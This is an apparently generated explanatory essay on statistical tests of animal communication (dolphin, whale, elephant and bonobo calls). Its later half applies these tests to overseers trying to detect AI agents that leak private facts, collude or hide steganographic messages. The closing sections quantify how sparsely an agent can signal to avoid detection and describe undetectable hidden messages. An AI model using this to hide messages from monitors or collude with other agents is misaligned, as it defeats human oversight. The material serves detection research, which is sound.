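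Even screening requires a reliable estimate of the slope, and datasets of animal recordings are usually small. Kershenbaum and colleagues generated artificial calls with known slopes and tried to recover them. For very repetitive signals, the usual method, fitting a straight line, gave the wrong slope once there were more than 256 types of call. They got steadier estimates by calculating the slope from the entropy of the calls. Real language doesn't lie on one straight line either. In *Hamlet*, for example, only the words ranked from about 50 to 600 come close to a slope of −1.

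The best evidence against the die-rolling explanation is the order of the whistles. *Parallels of Human Language in the Behavior of Bottlenose Dolphins* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Lusseau and McCowan, 2016) cites an analysis of 17 dolphins that found reliable correlations between whistles up to four places apart. Die rolling can't explain these correlations, because it produces each word independently of the last. Rao made the same argument in reply to Sproat's random signs, and it has the same limit here. A dolphin whose excitement rises and falls slowly would also produce correlated whistles, even if other dolphins learned nothing from them.

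Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues also report that more common whistles occur in more kinds of situation, such as play and feeding, just as more common words tend to have more meanings. This relates the whistles to something outside them, which is a step towards showing dependence. The comparison needs a careful baseline, though, because a whistle that researchers hear 50 times has more chances to occur in several situations than one they hear twice. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues themselves say that the similarities between dolphin behaviour and language need not have a linguistic or communicative origin.

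### Humpback song

A male humpback whale's song is a long stream of grunts, moans and squeaks with no obvious words, so researchers had to divide it into units before they could count anything. Arnon, Kirby and colleagues (2025), in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, did this with a method that human infants use on speech. Each syllable in a word makes the next fairly predictable, but almost any syllable can follow the end of a word, so a sudden drop in predictability is a clue that a new word has begun.

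The researchers had eight years of recordings from New Caledonia. For each year, they estimated the probability that one sound would follow another, and they cut the song wherever this probability fell to less than half of the previous one. A drop from 0.95 to 0.45 led to a cut, but a drop from 0.60 to 0.45 did not. They made an average of 1,562 cuts a year. They then ranked the resulting pieces by frequency and measured how well a straight line fitted a logarithmic graph of frequency against rank. R² was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. Stricter and looser thresholds gave similar results.

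A high R² is weak evidence by itself. Every ranked list slopes downwards, so a straight line will fit many of them fairly well. Comparisons with altered data are more informative. Arnon and colleagues shuffled the sounds within each song 1,000 times and repeated the whole procedure. The real fit was 23 standard deviations better than the shuffled average. For a harder comparison, they kept the order of the sounds and the spacing of the cuts but moved all the cuts along by a random number of places. The real fit was still 14 standard deviations better. This second comparison shows that the pattern depends on cutting at the drops in predictability, which a simple shuffle could not show.

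None of this is evidence of meaning. Ellen Garland, one of the researchers, says in Hebrew University's *Whale Song Has Structure Similar to Human Language* (2025), "Whale song is not a language; it lacks semantic meaning." She compares it to music, which has the same statistical structure. It is also unknown whether the whales notice the pieces that the method found.

Arnon and colleagues favour an explanation based on learning. Humpbacks learn their songs from one another, and sequences with a few very common parts are easier to learn. Over many rounds of copying, the parts that are easy to learn survive. *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* supports this with a memory game in which people learned and reproduced meaningless sequences. As the sequences passed from one player to the next, they developed recurring parts whose frequency distribution was very similar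 to that of words.

Simon Kirby, another member of the humpback team, has since found the same pattern in Bengalese finches, which also learn their songs. His group applied the same method to a few hundred samples of song. If the explanation is right, a good fit to Zipf's law is a sign that the singers learned by copying.

### Why common signals are short

Two further laws concern length. Zipf's law of brevity (also called the law of abbreviation) is that common words tend to be shorter than rare ones. Menzerath's law is that longer sequences tend to have shorter parts, so a long sentence is likely to have short clauses. The usual explanation is economy, since keeping the most common signals short saves an animal time and energy.

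Mason Youngblood of Stony Brook University tested these laws on 16 species of whales and dolphins and compared them with 51 human languages. Eleven of the 16 species followed Menzerath's law, according to Stony Brook University's *Whales and Humans Have Developed Similar Linguistic Features* (2025). The brevity law can be tested only on calls that have been sorted into types. Researchers had already done this for five of the species, and two of those followed the law. Youngblood says in Scientific American's *Whale Songs Obey Basic Rules of Human Languages* that the laws describe how animals convey the most information in the least time and with the least energy.

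The patterns are too widespread to be good evidence of a message. According to Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues, music and large biological molecules follow Menzerath's law, and the genetic code follows the brevity law. Dolphins' movements at the surface of the water also follow the brevity law, since the most common of about 30 movements tend to have the fewest components. Torre, Dębowski and Hernández-Fernández (2021) derived Menzerath's law for random typing as well, in *Can Menzerath's law be a criterion of complexity in communication?*

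*Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* describes the most direct test. People reproduced sequences from memory, each learning from the previous person's version, and nobody was communicating. The first sequences were random and showed no brevity law, but the law appeared in the first generation of copies and stayed at about the same strength. The average correlation between length and frequency was −0.31, compared with about −0.3 in natural languages. So the effort of producing sequences can create the law without a listener.

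Whether the law appears can also depend on the researcher's choices. *Brevity is not a universal in animal communication* reports that the evidence for it in the calls of small apes depends on the unit of analysis. A study of 11 bird populations, listed by the Complexity and Quantitative Linguistics Lab in Barcelona, found no strong evidence in any single population but did find some after pooling them. In National Geographic's *What the science of baby-speak can tell us about whale songs*, the whale biologist Shane Gero asks whether such patterns "are simply biological laws."

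### Predicting who a call is for

To study meaning, researchers record many calls and label each one with something outside the call, such as a predator, an activity or the animal that the caller is addressing. They train a program on some of the calls to predict the label from the sound, and test it on the rest. Then they run a permutation test, repeating the procedure with the labels shuffled among the calls. If the program does much better with the real labels, the calls depend on what the labels describe or on something connected with it.

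Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024), in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, used this method to ask whether elephants have something like names. They analysed 469 rumbles, the elephants' most common type of call, from 101 callers to 117 receivers in family groups in Kenya. For calls made over a distance, the receiver was the only adult in the family away from the caller, or the only elephant who answered or approached. For close calls, it was the elephant the caller was greeting or the calf she was looking after.

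The program was a random forest of 500 decision trees that vote on the answer. The researchers divided the 437 rumbles with a known caller into seven parts and tested the forest on each part after training it on the other six. It correctly identified the receiver for 27.5% of the rumbles, or about 120 calls. In 10,000 shuffled versions of the data, it averaged 8.0%, or about 35 calls, and never reached 27.5%.

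Chance accuracy is higher than 1 in 117 because the calls were unevenly spread among the receivers. One elephant received 40 of the 469 calls, so always naming that elephant would be right 8.5% of the time. The shuffled versions keep this unevenness, which makes them a fairer baseline than 1 in 117.

Shuffling also removes links that have nothing to do with names. Elephants have recognisable voices, and half of the callers had two receivers or fewer in the data. A program that recognised the caller's voice could therefore guess the receiver quite well. This may partly explain why the forest did well on rumbles to calves (46.8% correct among the calls it classified consistently) and badly on greetings (3.9%). Pardo and colleagues suggest instead that elephants use names more in some situations than in others.

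To separate names from voices, they compared pairs of calls by the same caller. Calls to the same receiver were more similar than calls to different receivers with the same type of relationship to the caller (p = 0.0003). They controlled for the situation and for whether both calls were made on the same day. But they measured similarity with a random forest trained on all of these calls, with the receivers labelled. Such a forest can partly memorise its examples, so it tends to group calls with the same label even if the labels are meaningless. They used a regression rather than a comparison with shuffled labels, which would have shown how much of the difference arose this way.

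They also tested whether different elephants use the same name for the same individual. They kept all the calls from one caller to one receiver in the same part of the data, so the random forest had to identify a receiver from other elephants' calls, which it failed to do.

| Calls tested | Receiver correctly named | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Same caller and receiver in training and test | 27.5% | 8.0% |
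| Receiver known only from other callers | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Calls that sounded more like the receiver than usual for that caller | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| Calls that sounded less like the receiver than usual for that caller | 32.6% | 17.9% |

The last two rows concern imitation. A dolphin addresses another dolphin by copying its signature whistle. The elephants probably don't imitate the receiver, because the random forest could identify the receiver even from calls that sounded less like that receiver than usual.

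The failure in the second row led to the main criticism. Yossi Yovel, a zoologist at Tel Aviv University, told National Geographic that fewer than 500 calls is very few for such a study, and that a call should count as a name only if more than one caller uses it. Pardo and colleagues think they may have had too few calls to find a shared label, or that elephants may have different but overlapping labels for the same individual, like nicknames. They did find some extra similarity between different callers' rumbles to the same receiver, but the effect was tiny and relied on the same similarity measure.

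### Repeated calls from one animal

Standard significance tests assume that observations are independent. Forty calls from one elephant are not independent, because they share her voice and often her mood and the day of the recording. Treating them as 40 independent observations, a mistake biologists call pseudoreplication, makes a result look more certain than it is.

Suppose a researcher records 40 calls from each of ten elephants, five of them during greetings and the other five while separated from their families. The 400 calls are worth fewer independent ones:

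effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of calls, m is the number per animal, and ρ is the correlation between calls from the same animal. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 400 / 20.5, or about 20. A difference between greetings and separations with an apparent p-value of 0.00006 would then have a corrected p-value of about 0.4. Recording more calls from the same ten elephants would barely increase the effective number.

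The researcher has to keep each elephant's calls together and shuffle the elephants, because shuffling individual calls assumes that any call could equally well have come from any elephant. There are only 252 ways to divide ten elephants into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 252, however many calls there are. The same applies to an AI agent that sends thousands of messages in one long run, because those messages share a prompt and a history.

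Pardo and colleagues dealt with part of this. Their regressions allowed for several pairs of calls from the same callers and receivers, and the main result held when they left out two elephants with unusually many calls. The 27.5% figure is more vulnerable. They had noticed that calls from the same day were more alike, but in this test they spread each caller's calls to a given receiver across the seven parts. One rumble could then be in the training data and another from the same morning in the test data, and the forest could match them by features of that morning. Shuffling also breaks this link, so the 8.0% baseline doesn't account for it. The cross-caller test rules out such matches between calls from the same caller to the same receiver, and its accuracy was no better than chance. That may mean that elephants don't share names, or that the forest had been relying on something else.

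### Playing the call back

A program can find differences that animals ignore. For example, meerkat calls differ between groups, but meerkats that hear them don't seem to tell the groups apart. In the terms used for the wholesaler's messages, the calls depend on the group, but receivers don't seem to use the dependence. *Female African elephant rumbles differ between populations and sympatric social groups* mentions the meerkats in discussing whether the group differences in elephant rumbles have any function. The differences in the rumbles may simply be a by-product of learning to vocalise.

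In a playback experiment, researchers play a recorded call when the event that prompted it is absent. If listeners behave as they would during the event, the call must be enough to cause the behaviour. In *Bee Threat Elicits Alarm Call in African Elephants*, King, Soltis and colleagues (2010) first played the sound of disturbed bees to elephants, which retreated, shook their heads and made a distinctive rumble. They then played those rumbles, without bee sounds, to other elephants, which also shook their heads more and retreated faster and further. A shared cause, such as bees that both groups could hear, cannot explain the second result.

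Pardo and colleagues tested their proposed names by playing recorded calls to 17 elephants. Each test call was a rumble that a known caller had originally addressed to the listener, and the control was a rumble from the same caller to another elephant. Fourteen elephants heard one call of each kind, at least a week apart and in varied order, from a hidden speaker about 50 metres away. Most recordings served as the test for one elephant and the control for another, so an unusually loud or urgent recording would tend to raise responses to both test and control calls.

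The elephants approached the speaker sooner (p = 0.009) and answered sooner (p = 0.005) after calls that had been meant for them than after control calls. They also made about 2.4 times as many calls in reply. One elephant called eight times and approached after the test call, but called only once and stayed where she was after the control. Only one elephant clearly responded more to the control.

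This experiment largely avoids the problems with the recordings. The listener hears the same voice in both conditions, and most elephants contribute one comparison each, so the effective sample size is about 17, which is still small. The researchers also measured how soon the elephants became vigilant and for how long, and found no significant difference in either. If we multiply the p-values by five to correct for the five measures, the results for approaching and for answering sooner stay below 0.05, at 0.045 and 0.025, while the result for the number of calls is borderline.

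The playback is good evidence that rumbles contain something specific to the receiver and that elephants react to it, but it is weaker evidence for names. A caller might use a particular tone with her sister, as people do with close relatives, and the sister might recognise that tone even if it isn't a label for her. The researchers allowed for the type of relationship, but two daughters of the same mother can still have different relationships with her. They write in The Conversation that they don't yet know where in a rumble the names are. If they could isolate one, they could splice it into another elephant's call and see whether the elephant it is supposed to name still responds.

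### Combinations of calls

Researchers have recently tested whether animals combine calls into larger meanings. In *Extensive compositionality in the bonobo communication system* (2025), Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analysed about 700 recordings of wild bonobos. For each call they noted more than 300 features of the context, including what the caller was doing and what happened afterwards. They treated calls that occur in similar contexts as similar in meaning, and checked whether the meaning of a pair of calls was related to the meanings of its parts. They found this relationship in four types of pair. In three of them, one call seemed to modify the other rather than just add to it, as "former" modifies "teacher" in "former teacher".

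This relates calls to outside facts, so it goes further than a frequency law. But the meanings are the researchers' summaries of when bonobos make each call. The study did not play recordings to bonobos to check whether they understand a pair of calls differently from its parts. A bonobo that is both travelling and excited might make one call for each reason, and the pair would then occur in contexts that resemble those of both calls.

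A dispute about chimpanzees shows that conclusions about combined meaning depend heavily on how it is defined. Researchers at a sanctuary found that adding a facial expression to a gesture made friendly responses more likely for some gestures and less likely for others. They concluded that the meaning of the combination did not come from the meanings of its parts. *Inconsistent effects of components as evidence for non-compositionality in chimpanzee face-gesture combinations?* challenges that conclusion. The conclusion is doubtful because a similar pattern occurs in English, where "not" makes "good" worse and "bad" better, yet the meanings of "not good" and "not bad" come from their parts in the same way.

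Sperm whales communicate with short series of clicks called codas. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, found that codas vary in rhythm, overall tempo, how their duration gradually changes from one coda to the next, and whether they include an extra click. Because whales can combine these features, the repertoire is nearly ten times larger than earlier catalogues suggested. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, also found differences in the sound of the clicks, which they compare to vowels. They argue that these differences are not a side effect of the whales' movements.

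With ten times as many codas, each one could carry up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more bits of information. The larger repertoire doesn't show how much of that capacity the whales use, and Sharma and colleagues note that, apart from information about the caller's identity in some codas, almost everything about the system remains unknown. They found that whales match each other's changes in timing. This suggests that listeners notice small differences, but something else, such as a shared activity, could make both whales speed up or slow down together. Playing a whale the same coda with and without the extra click would help to show whether the click matters to the listener.

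## How can one test whether outputs depend on something hidden?

The elephant researchers labelled each rumble with its receiver and checked whether the sound depended on the label. An overseer can treat an AI agent's messages in the same way, using a private fact as the label. For the wholesaler's agent, this is whether the warehouse is full. If X is the message and Y is the fact, their mutual information is:

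I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that message type x and state y occur together, and the sum runs over all pairs. If X and Y are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm is zero. An equivalent formula is H(X) − H(X|Y), the entropy of the messages minus the entropy that remains once we know the private fact.

The test has four steps:

1. Choose the suspected fact and a way of sorting messages into types, before looking at how the two are related.
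2. Count how often each type occurs in each state, and calculate the mutual information from these frequencies.
3. Shuffle the states among the messages and recalculate, many times over.
4. Compare the real value with the shuffled ones.

As with the elephants' calls, a positive result may come from something connected with the fact rather than the fact itself. A negative result applies only to the fact and types chosen for the test. An agent that reveals the wholesaler's debts would pass a test about the warehouse. So would an agent that reveals the warehouse's state through punctuation when the overseer counts only adjectives.

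### Apparent information in small samples

Suppose the overseer sorts 1,000 messages into 50 types, the private fact has 10 possible states, and the messages have nothing to do with it. The true mutual information is zero. But 1,000 messages spread over 500 combinations of type and state make an average of two per combination, and by chance some combinations will have five and others none. The formula counts this unevenness as information. The expected error is roughly

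(types − 1) × (states − 1) / (2N ln 2) = (49 × 9) / (2 × 1,000 × 0.693) ≈ 0.32 bits

where N is the number of messages. Identifying one of ten equally likely states takes 3.32 bits, so an overseer who trusted the estimate would conclude that each message gives away about a tenth of the secret. The approximation is slightly low in this case. If all types and all states are equally common, the error is nearer 0.37 bits. With 10,000 messages it falls to about 0.03.

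George Miller wrote about this bias in the 1950s. Neuroscientists now deal with it routinely, because they use mutual information to measure how much a nerve cell's firing reveals about a stimulus. *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations* reports that the estimates rose as the researchers sorted responses into more classes, even for randomly generated artificial responses. An overseer who sorts messages into more types will see the same rise. According to *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion*, a correction works well only if each state has enough observations relative to the number of response types. In the example, 100 messages per state and 50 types give a ratio of only 2. The median ratio in that study was 18.75, and matching it here would take about 9,400 messages.

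Shuffling the labels is a simple way to correct for bias in the estimate. In *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, researchers shuffled their labels 100 times and found that the estimated information was still above zero. They treated the average shuffled estimate as the bias and subtracted it from the real estimate, and they counted a cell as informative only if its real estimate exceeded the largest shuffled one. This works because the shuffled data have the same categories and frequencies as the real data, and so about the same bias. If the overseer's real estimate is 0.45 bits and the shuffled average is 0.37 bits, the messages reveal about 0.08 bits.

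### How much can a sample prove?

The p-value of a permutation test depends on the number of shuffles. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the formula

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that produce a statistic at least as large as the real one. If there is no dependence, the real data are just one more random arrangement. With 999 shuffles, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming top of all 1,000 arrangements, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.001.

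Many programs divide b by m instead, which gives a p-value of zero when no shuffle matches the real result. Phipson and Smyth calculate that if researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect. The usual correction for multiple tests multiplies each p-value by 30,000, which leaves the zeros unchanged. An overseer who searches through thousands of possible codes would have the same problem.

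A permutation test can show that mutual information is above zero, but showing that it is large is much harder. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) covers every method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. It proves that for 50 or more samples, this lower bound will nearly always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). That is 27 bits for 1,000 messages and only 47 for a million.

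This is because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the messages. If 1,000 messages are all different, they may come from a source with 150 million equally likely messages, which has an entropy of 27 bits, or from one with far more. Repeats would be very unlikely in either case, so one can't tell from the sample which it is.

This limit doesn't affect the example with ten states, where a message can reveal at most 3.32 bits. It would matter to an overseer who wanted to prove that an agent was leaking 128-bit encryption keys. With a thousand messages, the overseer could show that some information was getting out, but not that it amounted to 128 bits, unless they made assumptions about how the agent writes.

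### Agents that agree without communicating

An overseer who suspects two agents of coordinating can use the second agent's output as Y. The four steps stay the same, but the null model becomes much harder to choose. An ordinary shuffle pairs one agent's message with a random message from the other, so it shows how often agents with nothing in common would agree. But real agents may share a prompt, a task and much of their training, which could make them agree more often even without coordinating.

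These shared causes can make models' errors agree very closely without any signalling between the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information connects the two.

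Suppose two wholesalers use sales agents built on the same model, and neither agent can see the other's messages. On half of the days, both agents' instructions include a trade bulletin with the phrase "large surplus". On those days, each agent writes "large" 95% of the time, compared with 5% on other days. The two agents choose the same word on 90.5% of days, and the mutual information between their choices is 0.55 bits. Shuffled pairs agree only half the time. Over a few hundred days, the permutation test would be overwhelmingly significant. It would correctly detect that the choices depend on each other, but this dependence comes from the shared bulletin, without any communication between the agents.

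Conditional mutual information measures the dependence that remains once we know the context, Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(z) I(X;Y|Z = z)

Conditional mutual information is the average of the mutual information within each context. In the example, Z is whether the bulletin appeared. Each agent writes "large" 95% of the time on bulletin days and 5% of the time on other days, regardless of what the other agent writes, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

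A poorly chosen context can also hide a real leak. Suppose a sales agent knows that the warehouse is full only because its prompt includes a stock report. If the overseer tests for a link between the agent's messages and the warehouse but counts the whole prompt as context, there will be no link left to find, even if the messages reveal that the warehouse is full. The context should include what the agents legitimately share but not the secret.

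The same difficulty arises in a dispute over whether language models have become an "artificial hivemind" whose creative writing is all alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline for similarity. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a reply to an unrelated request. They attribute much of the reported similarity to the shared prompt, though some of it remained under their stricter comparison.

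### Shuffling within a context

The matching permutation test exchanges messages only between episodes with the same context. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why this is valid. If the context accounts for the whole link, X and Y are independent within each group, so every rearrangement inside a group is equally likely. On bulletin days, shuffled pairs of adjectives would agree 90.5% of the time, as the real pairs do, so the apparent coordination would disappear.

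Grouping outputs by context is easy when there are only two contexts, such as two kinds of day. But a working agent's context is a long prompt, a history and perhaps some documents, and the same combination may never occur twice. The overseer must then group contexts that are only similar, which *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) describes as very challenging when contexts differ in many ways.

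In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) study how large the groups should be. Large groups mix different contexts, so some of the innocent correlation remains and causes false positives. Small groups leave little to shuffle, so the test may miss real dependence. They prove that even groups of two lose only a limited amount of power if behaviour changes smoothly with context. With groups of two, the overseer finds two episodes with nearly the same context and guesses which of the first agent's messages belongs with which of the second agent's. If the messages are independent given the context, each guess has about a 50% chance of being right. Ten correct guesses out of ten would give a p-value of 1 in 1,024.

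Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that if the context varies continuously, any test that keeps its false positive rate below a chosen level for every possible innocent relationship does no better than chance at detecting a real one. Because no exact context recurs in the sample, a complicated enough effect of context could always explain the link.

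Shah and Peters note that testing is still possible if the context takes only a few values, or if the tester already knows how one of the variables behaves in each context. A company can get close to both conditions by running its own agents many times on the same prompt, but an overseer who has only logs of past conversations usually cannot.

### Simulated innocent agents

When agents respond to a changing stream of events, it may be easier to generate surrogate data, which are artificial data that keep the patterns that have an innocent explanation but lack the suspected link. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. Groups of ten agents played a game in which each agent picked a number and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses or exchange messages. After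 each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information about what two agents will do next that their current guesses provide together but neither provides alone. In one permutation test, which compares the real data with shuffled data, about 32% of 600 groups had a p-value below 0.05, when chance would produce about 5%. The test therefore found dependence in many groups that had no private channel.

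Riedl also simulated agents that each searched for the target by a fixed rule, always guessing the midpoint of the remaining range, with no attempt to coordinate. In one version of the analysis, removing the pattern expected from these agents reversed the results:

| Instructions to the agents | p-value after removing a steady trend over time | p-value after removing the simulated agents' pattern |
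|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Rules and a persona | 0.0000032 | 0.896 |
| Rules, a persona and advice to consider what others might do | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Another of Riedl's measures, based on how well the group's total error predicts its own next value, stayed significant under both methods. The reversal therefore does not refute all the evidence for synergy in these groups, but it does mean that an overseer should not rely on a single surrogate. Even the result of 0.025 does not indicate secret messages, because those agents could affect one another only through the "too high" or "too low" feedback that everyone received.

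Mistakes in building the comparison can be just as misleading. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analysed edits that AI agents had made to a wiki. A subtle error in constructing the test made collusion look highly significant (p ≈ 0.0005). After correction, the main pattern was that individual agents often made several edits in one session. The agents also coordinated, and the analysis flagged 4,320 revisions as communication, but the overall statistic mostly reflected agents working alone.

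### Two tests for bid rigging

Economists had to separate collusion from shared causes long before AI agents existed. Firms that compete honestly for road contracts all bid more for an expensive road, so their bids rise and fall together. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, worked out which patterns should remain after allowing for costs. They studied contracts from 1994 to 1998 in Minnesota and the Dakotas for seal coating, which makes road surfaces last longer. Authorities had previously punished the owners of three of the firms for rigging bids.

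Bajari and Ye's test of conditional independence checks whether two firms' bids are still related after accounting for the costs that all the firms can observe. They divided each bid by an engineer's estimate for the job, then predicted this ratio from the firm's distance to the site, how busy it was, its experience in the state, and the distance and free capacity of its rivals. They also allowed for differences between contracts and between the 11 largest firms. The residual is the part of the ratio that the prediction doesn't explain. If the firms compete, their residuals should be uncorrelated.

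For two firms with a correlation of r between their residuals over n contracts, the test statistic is

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] × √(n − 3)

About 95% of honest pairs should have a z between −1.96 and 1.96. Firms 2 and 4 both bid on 67 of the contracts, and their residuals had a correlation of −0.525. The logarithm term is −0.583 and √64 is 8, so z is −4.66. When one firm bid unexpectedly high, the other tended to bid low, as might happen if they took turns submitting sham bids. Four of the 23 pairs failed the test at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance. The firms in the other three failing pairs seldom bid against each other.

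The exchangeability test checks whether firms react to costs rather than to names. If two firms swapped locations and workloads, their bids should swap too. A firm that bids less aggressively against one particular rival breaks this rule. Only one pair, Firms 2 and 5, failed, with a p-value of 0.004. Multiplying by 23 to allow for the number of pairs gives about 0.09, so the failure may be due to chance. For AI agents, an overseer could sometimes test exchangeability directly by swapping two agents' names in an episode while keeping their prompts and tasks the same.

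Bajari and Ye at first left out firms' experience in the state, and many pairs of firms failed both tests. When they described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately suggested that firms needed to know each state's regulations. The missing cost variable had made honest firms look like cartels. An overseer who doesn't know that several agents use the same search tool could make the same mistake.

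The tests can also miss collusion. If every firm works out its honest bid and then adds 10%, the bids pass both tests, because the surcharge leaves the relationships between bids and costs intact.

Bajari and Ye therefore treated the failures as a reason to investigate further. They calculated the profit margins that competition and each suspected cartel would imply, and compared them with what two people who ran firms in the industry expected. Either cartel would have needed margins far above what these experts thought plausible, so the estimated probability of competition was close to 1. This conclusion relies on the experts' judgement, but it shows that even a z of −4.66 is not necessarily enough to establish collusion.

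### Tests for populations of agents

Researchers who control the agents can remove many shared causes by random assignment. *Colosseum* (2026) gave two randomly chosen agents a secret channel without suggesting that they collude. The control runs used the same task, prompt and ten random seeds for each of 19 models, so a consistent difference between the two sets of runs is good evidence that the channel had an effect. The channel reliably led to talk of collusion, but it did not reliably lead the agents to act in the pair's favour.

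Such experiments are rarely possible when the agents belong to different companies. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem of Keele University, proposes a detector for this case. One of its settings is an online market where suppliers' agents bid for contracts and some of them secretly agree on who will win. The market's operator can see messages, tool calls and timing, perhaps only in part, but not the models or their private prompts. The detector combines five signals, each of which can also have an innocent cause:

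| Signal | What the detector measures | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information across runs | Whether an agent's messages are related to the outcome, such as who wins | A supplier with low costs writes a confident bid and wins |
| Identity shuffle | Whether it matters which agent is paired with which outcome | Suppliers have different costs |
| Shift in wording | How far messages depart from the usual wording in that context | A company has changed its prompt |
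| Timing | How regular the gaps between messages are | Agents run on a schedule |
| Tool calls | How varied the calls and their contents are | The task always needs the same tools |

A trained classifier combines the five signals into one score. To set the threshold, the operator runs the detector on control episodes without collusion and picks a score that only 1% or 0.1% of them exceed. This also corrects for much of the bias in the mutual information estimates, since the control episodes share it. With 1,000 control episodes, however, the 0.1% threshold would depend on only the one or two highest scores.

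Ghanem's design assumes that mutual information is close to zero without collusion and that agents' identities are interchangeable. The low-cost supplier violates both assumptions. Bajari and Ye allowed for such differences before testing, whereas this detector relies on the control episodes to include them. The false positive rate holds only if new honest episodes resemble the controls. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reports that the same kind of guarantee failed for a monitor of models' activations when the researchers reworded the prompts.

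The plan for testing the detector is demanding. An adversary that knows how the detector works keeps changing its code to lower the score, and the researchers test the detector only on codes they did not use to train it. They also vary the share of messages the operator can see, and whether a signal stays within one session or is spread over several. But the article labels every number in its results tables as an illustrative placeholder, so it provides no evidence yet of how well the detector works. One informative measurement would be the detector's false positive rate on honest agents that share a model, a prompt and a task but cannot exchange messages.

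## When can a hidden message in generated text be detected?

An overseer who has no guess about the secret can only test whether the text differs from what an innocent sender would have written. In Cachin's model, a hidden message is detectable only to the extent that it shifts the distribution of the text away from that of innocent text, called the cover distribution.

### Relative entropy

The measure of this shift is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

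D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

P_C(x) is the probability that an innocent sender writes message x, and P_S(x) is the probability that a sender who is hiding something writes it. The base-2 logarithm of P_C(x)/P_S(x) is the evidence for innocence that message x provides, in bits, and D is the average of this evidence over innocent messages. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

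Suppose the wholesaler's agent normally writes "large" in 80% of its messages. It then starts using the word to signal that the warehouse is full, which happens on a random half of the days, so "large" falls to 50%. The relative entropy is

0.8 log₂ (0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 log₂ (0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits per message

An overseer who flags the agent if it writes "big" at least seven times in 13 messages would catch it half the time, with a false positive rate of 0.7%.

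A more cautious agent might signal so rarely that the frequency of "large" falls only from 80% to 78.5%. The relative entropy would be about 0.001 bits per message, so detection would take many more messages.

### How many messages does a test need?

Cachin's inequality relates relative entropy to the two errors a test can make. If α is the false positive rate and β is the share of hidden messages that the test misses (1 minus the recall), then

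α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D

This follows because processing data can never increase relative entropy. A test processes a message into a verdict of "flag" or "no flag". The left side is the relative entropy between the verdicts on innocent senders and the verdicts on senders who are hiding something, so it cannot exceed the relative entropy between the two groups' messages.

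With n independent messages, the right side becomes nD. An overseer who wants to catch half of the cases at a 1% false positive rate has α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, so the left side is

0.01 log₂ (0.01 / 0.5) + 0.99 log₂ (0.99 / 0.5) ≈ 0.919 bits

At 0.001 bits per message, the overseer needs at least about 920 messages. Catching 90% of cases at the same false positive rate takes at least 3,210 messages.

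No test can work with fewer messages than these minimums, and even the best test may need more. For the cautious agent, the best test is to count how often it writes "large". Catching half of the cases at a 1% false positive rate then takes about 3,850 messages, or more than ten years at one message a day.

If a warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner, α is zero and the inequality simplifies to a miss rate of at least 2^(−nD). After 1,000 messages at 0.001 bits each, the warden still misses at least half of the cases. Stein's lemma shows that, for any fixed false positive rate, the best test's miss rate eventually halves about once every 1/D messages, or every 1,000 messages in this example.

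These calculations assume that the messages are independent and that the sender hides something in all of them or in none. They also assume that the overseer knows the distributions of the agent's normal text and of its text with hidden messages. An overseer who knows neither will usually need more data.

### Messages that no test can find

If D is zero, the inequality holds only when the recall equals the false positive rate. A test that flags 1% of innocent messages then also flags 1% of messages that hide something, and its AUROC is 0.5. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure. More text or computing power doesn't help, because innocent messages and messages that hide something have the same distribution. The agent whose adjectives look like coin tosses is perfectly secure if they also looked that way before it began signalling.

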